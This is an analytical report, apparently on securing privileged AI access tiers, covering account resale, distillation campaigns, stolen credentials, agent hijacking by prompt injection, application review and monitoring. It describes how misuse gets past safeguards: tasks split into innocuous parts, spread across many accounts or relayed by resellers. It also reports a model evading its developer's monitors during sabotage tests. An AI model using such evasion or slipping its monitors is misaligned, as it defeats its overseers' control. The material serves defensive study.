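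Customers have a similar problem when a restaurant keeps its name but quietly changes owners. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name, which summarises their reputation. If customers can't see a change of ownership, firms will always trade names, and good firms will never be the only buyers of good names. If they were, customers would pay the full price to any firm with a good name, and a bad firm could profit by buying one too.

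*Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) found that good firms can't keep bad firms from buying good names by outbidding them. Good firms may even have less use for a bought name, because they can earn their own. In the same model, the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. Prices for accounts on an AI platform should behave similarly, so giving old accounts more privileges also makes them more valuable to buyers.

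Account sales limit how much trust a long clean record can justify. In the earlier example with no patient abusers, only one in 145,000 clients with 500 clean requests was malicious. Suppose that one client in 1,000 sells its account each month, a fifth of the buyers are malicious, and those buyers wait a month before misusing the accounts. At any moment, about one clean account in 5,000 would belong to a malicious buyer, 29 times the earlier share. Requiring 5,000 clean requests instead of 500 wouldn't help, because the buyer would get the longer record with the account.

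Resale also lowers R, the replacement cost in the condition for profitable misuse. If a platform requires a year of good behaviour but someone sells year-old accounts for $60, a banned operator can buy one and return the same day.

In theory, resale could also give owners who are about to leave a platform a reason to keep behaving well, which they otherwise have little of. Filipovich (2000) examined this idea in several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes in any of them and could make outcomes worse.

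### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The best-documented account networks on an AI platform were allegedly used to copy a model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 per account on average.

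| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What led Anthropic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe versions of political questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, metadata that pointed to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
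| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax was responsible for nearly four fifths of the exchanges. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges. Moonshot's accounts came through several types of access, which made it harder for Anthropic to see that they were connected.

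The laboratories gained access to the models through proxy services, which resell access to models from American companies. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests from other customers. This is a cheap way to build a convincing record, because the reseller's ordinary customers supply and pay for the harmless requests that an operator working alone would have to invent and pay for. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

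Anthropic could tell little from individual requests. Its example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many honest customers might send. The prompt became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic connected the accounts through their internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their platforms.

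Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An account's standing can therefore become more valuable after the operator acquires it, because ordinary access often extends to the company's later releases.

In response, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations, which it said were the routes operators most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. All three depend on what kind of organisation the client claims to be, so someone who can fake a university or a startup doesn't need a track record. The security programmes come closest to a capability tier, but Anthropic did not report that any of the 24,000 accounts had relaxed safeguards. The laboratories mostly wanted reasoning, coding and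 tool use, which ordinary customers could get.

The campaigns are good evidence that one operator can run tens of thousands of accounts on a platform that is looking for them. Because they were bulk extraction by companies, they don't show that AI agents have earned their way into capability tiers.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Babu's Reuters story, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. China's Ministry of Commerce did respond to a later accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by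 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Anthropic can reliably count accounts and requests, but it inferred who was behind them, even though it expressed high confidence. It also had a political interest in the accusation, since the same post used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that commentators were sceptical and pointed to Anthropic's own disputes over training data. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits at that point.

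The next campaign was larger. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A per-account usage limit low enough to slow the campaign much would also have annoyed honest customers.

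### The market for resold access

The customers include distillers, but Uren also lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists in mainland China, where the American companies don't offer their models. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly on GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram. They take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad.

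*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists specialist suppliers: farms that acquire accounts in bulk, services that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, brokers who create false credentials, and resellers of unused quota. An operator can therefore buy any part of the process it does badly, including recruiting people to take identity checks.

Okta found discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions, and Uren gives the same range for Chinese customers. These discounts are a poor guide to the price of a good account, because cheap accounts explain only part of them. Some resellers split one subscription among several customers, sell the customers' conversations to companies that train models, or charge for a leading model and secretly substitute a weaker one.

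Much of the rest comes from promotional credit. Poison Claude, the reseller that charges 5–15% of the official price, told customers that it pooled accounts with bonus credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service gives new customers. A mistake in its settings revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. Another service, Ecomagent, attributed its prices to startup credits. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credit, and Anthropic offers up to $100,000. If a reseller obtained the full Google grant and sold it at a tenth of its face value, it would collect $35,000 from one successful application. A grant that large deserves more careful review than a $100 credit, even though neither unlocks a risky capability.

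Poison Claude's customers bought a key to the reseller's gateway, which forwarded their requests through accounts that the reseller still controlled. The track record of an account in such a pool combines the conduct of many unrelated customers. If one of them asks for something dangerous, the platform may ban the account, but that customer can continue through another.

IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times interview with Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, reports discounts of up to 97% on AI model access sold underground. At that rate, access worth $200 a month would cost $6. Because AI companies watch for abuse, some sellers also promise free new login details if the first account is banned.

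A buyer with such a guarantee pays nothing to replace an account until the guarantee runs out. Under the condition for profitable misuse, closing accounts would then not deter these buyers even if the platform detected every violation. The seller bears the cost of replacements, and can presumably offer them because stolen accounts are plentiful. But sellers of accounts verified with rented identities would not guarantee that an account would last. This comparison relies on advertisements from different markets, but it fits the idea that an identity check makes accounts harder to replace.

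Sellers may also cheat buyers. One vendor offered Okta's researchers an account on an AI video service for $40 and claimed that a newly created account would last longer than a hacked one, whose real owner might notice. The promised paid membership was fake, and a criminal forum had already banned the vendor for cheating customers. If half of such purchases fail, a working account costs twice the advertised price on average.

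### Stolen sessions and keys

A thief usually doesn't need a password to hijack an account. After someone logs in, the website gives their browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps them logged in. Programs use API keys for the same purpose. Anyone who copies a token or key can often act as the client without logging in, so a second login factor, such as a code sent to a phone, doesn't help.

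Criminals collect these tokens with infostealers, malicious programs that copy login data from infected computers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined one batch that a seller gave away on Telegram on August 2, 2026, to attract subscribers. The batch came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries.

| Provider | Different tokens found | Not yet expired | Machines with a token | Share of all machines |
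|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 | 30% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 | 7% |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 | 4% |
| Cursor (a coding tool) | 32 | 16 | 26 | 0.4% |

Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held tokens related to AI depends on counting Google tokens, which open all of a person's Google services, including email. The figure for Anthropic is a better measure of how often an infostealer finds a login specifically for an AI model. OpenAI is missing from the table because it uses a different kind of token, but Okta separately found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI.

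An unexpired token may be unusable because the provider has noticed the theft and logged the person out, or because the person's employer accepts connections only from its own network. Okta also sells protection against stolen sessions. But the small, free batch contained 24 API keys that still worked, for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other services. Criminals with paid subscriptions to such data presumably have many more.

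Stealing AI access through a company's cloud account is known as LLMjacking, a term from the security company Sysdig. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated for victims. In one case, a reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim with almost $1 million in charges, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). In another, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours.

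Several victims had never turned on AI services in their cloud accounts, so the attackers turned them on and left the companies with the bill. The companies had no record as AI customers, but their existing business with the cloud provider was enough for this to work. An attacker with a stolen account can therefore exploit trust that its owner earned for something else.

The thieves and the resellers are often different people. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some groups concentrate on breaking in, while others run gateways called "LLM Mixers" that combine stolen access and sell it. Someone who can't break into a company can therefore still use a stranger's account, and the police have one more party to trace before they reach the buyer. Okta warns that stolen AI access makes it far harder to trace malicious activity to its source. An attacker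 who uses a stolen account acts under someone else's name and lowers q, the chance that the authorities reach them, in the formula with legal risk.

These cases mostly concern free usage. An approved penetration tester's session would be worth more to an attacker, because it could give access to exploit writing, which no amount of ordinary credit can buy.

After a theft, the platform has to decide what to do with the victim's record. Some AI providers respond to suspected abuse by logging the user out and removing the stored payment card, which limits the damage without punishing the victim. But a platform that always forgave misuse after a reported theft would encourage false reports, the equivalent of credit washing. The platform can judge these reports better if it knows which device and network the requests came from.

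### Honest clients with hijacked agents

An attacker can also use prompt injection to influence an account's agent without taking over the account. Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and nothing in the text reliably separates the two. Developers have made progress in training models to resist it, but an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

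Hijacking an agent can lead to ordinary theft. CSO Online's *AI agents can bypass guardrails and put credentials at risk* reports on Okta's tests of agents such as OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents on a user's computer. The researchers manipulated one agent into revealing a login token in a screenshot. Another tried to take session cookies to get around a login. The tests show that agents can be manipulated into leaking credentials, but they don't measure how often attackers succeed. In September 2025, Brett Winterford of Okta told SC Media that intruders were already sometimes using the AI tools on victims' computers against them.

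Hijacking an agent is more dangerous when its account is trusted, because the model refuses fewer requests. If an attacker takes over an ordinary customer's agent and asks for a working exploit, the safeguards should still stop the request, but an agent with Red Team Access or Daybreak Red might comply. That agent may also already have passwords for the systems its owner is testing, and unusual requests from a penetration tester attract less suspicion than the same requests from most other customers.

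Clients in cybersecurity tiers are also unusually exposed to prompt injection. The work that justifies their higher tier involves agents analysing malware, reading reports from strangers and exploring websites that other people control. Much of this material comes from attackers, the people most likely to attempt prompt injection, and they can choose what it contains.

A company with a hijacked agent may learn of the misuse only when the platform asks about it. The company's good record can delay the discovery if the platform gives the account the benefit of the doubt for the first few strange requests.

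### Tying access to its holder

Platforms can make an account harder to transfer by requiring something difficult to copy. The strictest published example for individuals is the hardware security key that OpenAI requires for Daybreak. The key stores a secret and uses it to answer a challenge at each login. The secret never leaves the key, so a fake login page can't capture it.

OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone or computer or in a password manager for this purpose. The key must supply proof of its model when the user registers it, and OpenAI checks that its secret can't be copied or backed up. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to comply, a month later than Biometric Update had reported. A member who removes the key or turns off the account's extra security can lose access, and must then verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

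This makes it much harder to sell login details in bulk. A seller has to hand over a physical object instead of sending a password in seconds, and someone with a thousand accounts would have to manage a registration for each. An individual seller can still mail the key to a buyer. Okta, which sells passkey systems, has not yet seen passkeys in any of the fake sign-up campaigns it tracks, but it acknowledges that the requirement won't stop a determined person from creating an account.

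A hardware key protects the login but not necessarily the session that follows, because an infostealer can copy the session token once the owner has logged in. Device-bound sessions tie the token to the computer that received it, so a copy doesn't work elsewhere. Chrome has supported them on Windows since version 145, but each website also has to adopt them, and few have so far. A platform could require them first for capability tiers, where there are few clients and the inconvenience is easier to justify.

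Programs need a different solution because they can't press a button on a device. Many use a static API key, which works until someone cancels it. Okta recommends short-lived tokens that a program renews automatically. If a thief can't renew the token, a one-hour expiry would limit the loss to about $4,200 at $100,000 a day, the rate Google's investigators saw in the worst cases. But infostealers can also copy the longer-lived credential used for renewal, so clients have to store it separately, preferably in a form that works only for the original program.

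OpenAI also limits where a stolen key is useful. A Daybreak key works only in a project that the organisation's owner has enabled, and the default project can't qualify. A key that a thief finds in a forgotten script therefore probably won't have Daybreak access. For GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest of the specialised models, requests must also come from an internet address on an approved list. This stops a thief on another network, but not one who has broken into the approved network. The address rule also suits companies better than independent researchers, whose addresses change when they travel or work from home.

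Anthropic's seat limits and OpenAI's ban on resale are contract terms, so they mainly deter companies with a reputation to lose. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can enforce such a rule just by counting logins, because one seat can easily serve many people. Some resellers already divide one subscription among several customers, and a gateway would make all of those customers' requests look like the work of one busy employee.

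| Control | Account sold to a stranger | Holder relays strangers' requests | Stolen credentials | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | Slows the handover | No effect | Stops stolen passwords, not copied sessions | No effect |
| Device-bound session | Buyer has to log in again | No effect | Stops a copied session on another device | No effect |
| Short-lived token | Little effect | No effect | Shortens the misuse | Little effect |
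| Approved network | Stops buyers elsewhere | No effect | Stops thieves elsewhere | No effect |
| Seat limit and resale ban | Deters firms with a contract to lose | Same, if the platform finds out | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow permissions for each agent | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage |

The second column matters most for the current resale market, because resellers such as Poison Claude keep the accounts and relay customers' requests through them. A relay passes every device and network check because the reseller is the registered account holder. Platforms have to detect relays from the pattern of requests, as Anthropic did with the distillers.

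Nearly all of these controls fail against a hijacked agent because the request comes from the right account, device and network, and the right person started the job. The owner can reduce the damage by giving the agent access only to what its current task needs. For example, an agent that sorts incoming bug reports doesn't need permission to write exploits, even if its company has that permission. The company could give exploit writing to a separate agent that never reads messages from strangers and starts only when an employee approves the target. This is somewhat less convenient for the company. A platform can make restricted access the default by relaxing safeguards only for agents that someone has specifically approved.

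None of the technical controls would detect the sale that Tadelis describes, in which someone buys the business itself. A small security firm with Red Team Access could get a new owner and keep its staff, computers, office network and hardware keys. The platform could require approved organisations to report a change of ownership, and then suspend their access until someone has decided whether the new owner should have it, much as OpenAI makes individuals reapply after they remove a security key. An honest buyer would lose access for a few days during the review. Because a dishonest buyer might not report the purchase, the platform would also have to check company registers from time to time.

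## Human review of applications

When a security firm gets a new owner, someone has to decide whether the owner should keep the firm's access. A human reviewer can ask what the owner plans to do with the firm and whether the people named in the original application still work there. The firm's reputation score isn't enough to decide this because the firm earned it under the old owner, and an identity check only establishes the new owner's name.

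Reviewers have limited time for each application, though, and they accept some proofs that agents can now produce.

### What a reviewer adds

*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) lists the tasks that make up "know your customer" at banks: confirming who a customer is, establishing what the customer's normal activity should look like, and looking harder at customers who pose more risk. An identity check only confirms who the customer is.

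A reviewer also judges the purpose of the application. Anthropic asks every applicant to its Cyber Verification Program to describe their security work and how they will use Claude. Applicants for Specialized Access, the highest tier, must also explain what they can't do with the tier below. Applicants can't meet either requirement by pointing to a good record, since it covers only what the client has done so far.

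The evidence must also fit the applicant. A certificate can be genuine and belong to someone else, so Anthropic wants the name on each document to match the person or organisation it is verifying. A reviewer might also notice that a firm with three employees wants 75 seats, or that a company registered last spring advertises ten years of experience. A platform could automate some of these comparisons, but only for mismatches someone has anticipated.

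Reviewers can also ask questions that the applicant didn't expect. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, tested how much this helps with licences for radioactive materials. In GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators invented three companies, rented an office for each, left the offices bare and applied for licences. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that they designed the test to fail. In two cases, officials looked closely at the business during a site visit and refused the licence. In the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and the company got a licence.

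Three cases are too few to calculate an error rate. But all three companies were fictitious, so the outcome depended largely on how hard the official pressed. In 2019 the regulator updated its guidance to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants. An AI platform can't visit every small security firm, and an agent can answer written questions fluently. A live conversation with a named tester about a past job would be harder to fake and at least require a person to take part.

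Even a diligent reviewer may lack the information needed to judge an application. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, point out that AI developers design their access programmes without a full view of the threats, while the US government has classified intelligence. An intelligence agency may know something about a company that looks ordinary to Anthropic. Anthropic's joint reviews with the government should help with Specialized Access, but Anthropic doesn't describe a similar arrangement for the two lower tiers.

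### The evidence for Red Team Access

Red Team Access, the middle tier, unlocks exploit development, and what Anthropic asks for depends on who is applying. A testing firm needs only one of four proofs in its own name:

- a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws, which can name whoever found each one
- a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may assign the catalogue's entries
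- full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST)
- a testing accreditation, such as one from the industry body CREST.

A smaller firm with none of these needs all four of the following: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a recent client reference, statement of work or test report.

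Companies that test their own systems must show evidence of a serious security programme, such as an outside auditor's certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. They must also name the team and its lead, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and provide certifications, public work or a redacted test report.

| Evidence | What an agent could do alone | Who can confirm it | What else it takes |
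|---|---|---|---|
| Public information about services | All of it | Nobody independent | Very little |
| Redacted report or statement of work | Write a convincing one | The client, if the reviewer can reach it | A real job, if the document is honest |
| Published research | Most of it | Other specialists | Good findings |
| CVE credit | Find and report the flaw | The software's maintainers or a numbering authority | A name to receive the credit |
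| Client reference | Draft it | The client | A customer or an accomplice |
| Conference talk | Prepare it | The organisers | A speaker |
| Tester's certification | Help a candidate study | The issuer | A person who passes the exam |
| Year-old registration | Fill in the forms | The company register | A legal owner and a year's wait |
| Accreditation or FIRST membership | Prepare the paperwork | The institution | An organisation that the institution accepts |
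| Security audit certificate | Prepare the paperwork | The auditor | Working controls, if the audit is honest |

An operator can register many companies at once and wait out the required year for all of them together, just as with accounts. Certifications are a better obstacle to an operator with many companies, because fifty small firms would need a hundred certified testers between them, and a reviewer could notice the same tester's name on two applications.

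Redacted reports are probably the weakest evidence among the documents that look substantial. Even an honest firm has to hide its client's name and the details of the flaws, which a reviewer would need to verify the report. A client reference is better because the reviewer can call the client, preferably on a number the reviewer found independently.

Outside confirmation is only as reliable as the institution that gives it. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates security compliance, of fabricating evidence for two common security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The whistleblower also accused Delve of sending customers to auditors who approved the evidence without proper checks. Delve denies this and says that its materials were standard templates and that independent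 auditors were responsible for the final opinions. Anthropic accepts both kinds of certificate from in-house teams. If the accusation is true, some companies may hold certificates for controls that nobody tested, perhaps without knowing it.

### What a vulnerability credit proves

A testing firm with one recent CVE credit is exempt from everything on the smaller firm's list, including the certified testers and the year of registration. Of the four proofs that give this exemption, a CVE credit is the one an agent can do most to earn.

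Agents can find the flaws, as XBOW did in 2025. Anthropic's public count of its own vulnerability findings stood at 37,966 candidates on November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. The findings had led to 733 public advisories.

Credits are also becoming more common. In *The pressure*, Stenberg expected curl, the data-transfer program he founded, to publish at least 60 CVEs in 2026. He had earlier put the usual number at about twelve a year. Every flaw found in curl in the past few years was low or medium severity, and Anthropic's list sets no minimum severity for a credit. A platform that wanted stronger proof could ask for a serious flaw in widely used software, though models will presumably find more of those too.

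A credit is good evidence that someone, or some agent, working under the firm's name can find real flaws, but it doesn't show who will use the access. The person who found the flaw may have left the firm, and approval can cover up to 75 people and any agents they run. Like a low error rate, the credit is better evidence of competence than of intent.

Anthropic never relies on the credit alone, which is the best reply to this objection. The applying firm must also pass business verification, describe its work and keep its data available for monitoring. It must attest to several security controls, including background checks, phishing-resistant logins and devices it controls. Meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic can withdraw access later.

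Anthropic also prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry or an issuer's page. A LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. In an earlier GAO test, reported in 2007, investigators obtained a genuine licence for radioactive material, altered it, and used it to arrange purchases of a dangerous quantity. A seller who checked the licence with the regulator would have discovered the alteration. As of March 2026, the regulator still did not require sellers to make this check for the less dangerous quantities it controls.

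These conditions make a forged credit hard to use and give Anthropic a company to pursue if something goes wrong. They do less to stop a dishonest firm from using a genuine credit that an agent earned for it, because that credit would pass any check at the source. The attested controls don't fill this gap, because an applicant who intends misuse can lie about them. Anthropic could require one certified tester as well as the credit, or ask someone at the firm to explain how the firm found the flaw. Requiring a certified tester would exclude some skilled people who never bothered to get certified. Hearing the explanation would take a reviewer perhaps half an hour, which seems reasonable before granting access to exploit writing.

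### Applying fifty times

Reviewers make mistakes, and a patient operator can give them many opportunities. If reviewers wrongly approve a share e of unfit applications, and each decision is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n applications succeeds is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose reviewers wrongly approve one in 50 unfit applications. An unfit applicant then has a 2% chance of approval with one application, but a 64% chance of at least one approval with 50 applications (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

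Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access, its lowest cybersecurity tier, within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. At that pace, a firm that kept being rejected for Red Team Access could get about 17 decisions in a year. The wait slows down a single firm that keeps reapplying, but 50 firms could apply on the same day and all get decisions two weeks later.

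| Situation, with a 2% chance per application | Chance of at least one approval |
|---|---|
| 50 unconnected firms apply once each | 64% |
| One firm reapplies for a year, and each decision is independent | 29% |
| One firm resubmits the same evidence, and reviewers always reach the same decision | 2% |
| 50 firms apply in turn, with a 10% chance after each refusal that the platform links and blocks them all | 17% |

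In practice, reviewers' decisions are rarely independent. If an application is unconvincing because the firm has no clients, a second reviewer will probably notice this too, so further attempts add little to the chance of approval. A reviewer who can see the earlier refusals also has a reason to be more suspicious.

Links between applicants also make the reviews less independent, and this helps the platform even more. Fifty firms run by one operator may share an address, a payment card, a certified tester or phrases in their applications. Once a reviewer connects them, the platform can treat them as one applicant and re-examine any it has already approved. Even a modest chance of making the connection has a large effect, as the last row shows.

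Identity limits reduce the number of attempts. Anthropic allows one application per organisation, so each new attempt needs another registered business and another person to verify. The obstacle is smaller for Defense Access, which individuals can also get. If the platform never linked the attempts, 50 of them would produce one approval on average and cost about $2,500, at the $50 asking price for a rented identity.

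An operator can also learn from refusals. Anthropic invites rejected applicants to return with stronger evidence, which is fair to an honest firm that forgot a document. But suppose a dishonest operator learns enough from each refusal to raise its chance of approval by two percentage points, from 2% on the first attempt to 4% on the second, and so on. Its chance of being approved within five attempts would be 27%, compared with 10% if it learned nothing. A platform can limit this by telling applicants which document is missing without explaining what made the reviewer suspicious.

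### Microsoft's verified publishers

Microsoft puts a blue "verified" badge on apps from companies that have confirmed their identity through its partner programme, and users see the badge when an app asks for access to their work account. In December 2022, Microsoft learned that attackers had enrolled in the programme by posing as legitimate companies. The attackers used the badge to trick people, mainly in Britain and Ireland, into giving malicious apps access, and then copied the victims' email (Microsoft, 2023).

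Proofpoint's *The Dangerous Consequences of Threat Actors Abusing Microsoft’s “Verified Publisher” Status* describes three malicious apps from three publishers. All three used the same infrastructure and targeted the same organisations. Each publisher displayed a name that closely resembled a real company's, but Microsoft had verified a slightly different name. In two cases, Microsoft granted verification one day after the attackers created the app.

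When phishers obtained Microsoft's verified badge, Microsoft mostly failed to confirm their identity, and there is little sign that anyone reviewed what their apps were for. Urgent Communications' *Phishers trick Microsoft into granting them 'verified' Cloud Partner status* describes the eight criteria for the badge as largely technical. Microsoft's documentation warned that a publisher could meet them without its app being any good. A reviewer could have asked why an unknown company with a day-old app wanted to read executives' email, or telephoned the real company. The process didn't involve the impersonated companies, so they had little chance of noticing the impersonation.

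Microsoft disabled the apps and the fraudulent accounts, notified the affected customers and assigned its Digital Crimes Unit to pursue the attackers. It also tightened its vetting but did not publish details. Withholding them is a sensible precaution, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the improvement. Microsoft told Proofpoint that a publisher who changes its name has to go through verification again.

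A later case at another Microsoft service suggests that stricter identity checks would not have been enough. From at least May 2025, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest sold digital signatures that made malware look like legitimate software. Applicants to Microsoft's signing service had to pass detailed identity validation, and Microsoft thinks the group very likely did so with stolen American and Canadian identities. The group created more than 1,000 certificates and hundreds of cloud accounts and subscriptions. Its customers, including ransomware gangs, paid thousands of dollars for the signatures.

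Microsoft revoked the certificates and disrupted the business in May 2026. All the signing had gone through an email address associated with very few internet addresses. Each application presumably named a real person and looked fine on its own, so a reviewer would have needed to see the accounts together to find the pattern.

### When reviewers have too much to read

AI has made applications easier to write but not much quicker to check. The clearest evidence comes from curl, which began paying outsiders for reports of security flaws in 2019. Stenberg recalls in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of reports used to describe a real flaw. In 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist.

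Three or four members of a seven-person security team each spent half an hour to three hours on every report. In one week in July 2025 the team received eight reports, which would have taken 12 to 96 hours of its members' time. Some members had only three hours a week for the project.

Stenberg's team could dismiss obviously bad reports in minutes, but needed much longer to disprove a long, well-argued report of an imaginary flaw. Reviewers of access applications should expect the same problem, because an agent can give a sham firm a polished website, a plausible description of its work and a detailed test report. Good writing used to be weak evidence that an applicant was serious, but it now provides almost no evidence.

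Several of curl's defences failed. It required people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. Bans failed because the same people could open new accounts. The project ended its payments at the end of January 2026, and by April worthless reports had stopped being a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Better AI tools may be part of the reason. An access platform can't copy this solution, because the access itself is the reward.

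The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities recovered to about 15%, but the workload did not fall. By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg spent nearly all his time on them, and his wife became worried about his hours. The comparison with access applications is imperfect, because reviewing an application takes less work than fixing a flaw. But a platform can be overwhelmed even if all its applicants are honest and competent. Anthropic's Red Team reviews were already taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

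The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, describes the maintainers' relief and his fear that a backlog would arrive when they reopened, but none did. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of which described a real flaw. An AI company could also pause applications, but honest defenders would then have to wait while any attacker it had already approved kept working.

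Overloaded reviewers are more likely to make mistakes, which helps anyone who applies repeatedly. If rushed reviewers wrongly approved one unfit application in 20 instead of one in 50, the chance of at least one approval in 50 independent attempts would rise from 64% to 92%. An operator could also cause the overload by submitting many applications.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, limits each lead investigator to six applications a year, according to its *Apply Responsibly* (2025). Some researchers had used AI tools to submit more than 40 in a single round, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH to reject research applications written by AI*. Only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, so the limit affects few people. It works because NIH knows who its investigators are. On a platform that treats each new account as a new applicant,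 the same rule would hardly slow an agent down.

NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially written. That rule would be less suitable for an access programme, since an honest security firm may well use Claude to fill in Anthropic's form. NIH forbids its reviewers to use AI for their critiques, so AI speeds up the writing of applications but not their review. An AI company could use models to check that links work, names match and certificates appear in the issuer's directory. The reviewers would then have more time to call clients and question the people who will use the access.

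## Monitoring, limits and deposits after access is granted

Even careful reviewers will sometimes approve the wrong client, and some clients they rightly approve will later lose control of an account or an agent. A platform therefore needs protections that still work after someone has deceived it. A good test of each protection is whether it would stop a client who built a clean record to mislead the platform.

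Some protections fail this test because they also depend on the record. OpenAI, for example, makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and uses more context when monitoring those users. This is a sensible way to treat accounts with bad records, but a patient client with a clean record gets the ordinary refusals and monitoring until OpenAI notices something wrong.

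### Judging requests together

Stateful monitoring means judging a request together with earlier requests from the same account or linked accounts. Many safety filters judge each conversation separately, so they can miss a dangerous task that someone has split into parts that each look harmless.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They assembled difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refuse to answer. A weaker model without safeguards then broke each question into parts, asked a stronger model each part and combined the answers. On the biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, but the attack succeeded 50.6% of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, so the weaker model would have guessed some of them correctly without help.

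Filters that read each part separately did poorly. When tested on the parts, a standard filter ranked a random harmful item above a random harmless one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 76%.

Brown and colleagues then gave the detector a memory, which kept the 30 most suspicious requests from a history of up to 400 so that the detector could judge them together. This raised the score from 76% to 79% with one model and from 71% to 86% with a larger one. Keeping the most suspicious requests is better than keeping the latest ones, because a client can't push an old request out of the memory by sending harmless ones. But false alarms rose significantly when a harmful user's history was mostly harmless.

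A good record does little to protect a deceptive client from this kind of monitoring, because a suspicious request still counts after a year of spreadsheet questions. But the method assumes that the platform can trace all of a user's requests to that user.

Monitoring can also cover the agent's own conduct, which identity checks and reviewers largely miss. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, the company checks for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. These checks are imperfect, and Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Those tests measured what the model could do when told to, and in OpenAI's other tests, it was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

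### One task across many accounts

If an operator splits a task into 100 parts and sends each through a different account, each account's history contains only one harmless-looking request. Monitoring that remembers each account's requests separately therefore can't combine the parts.

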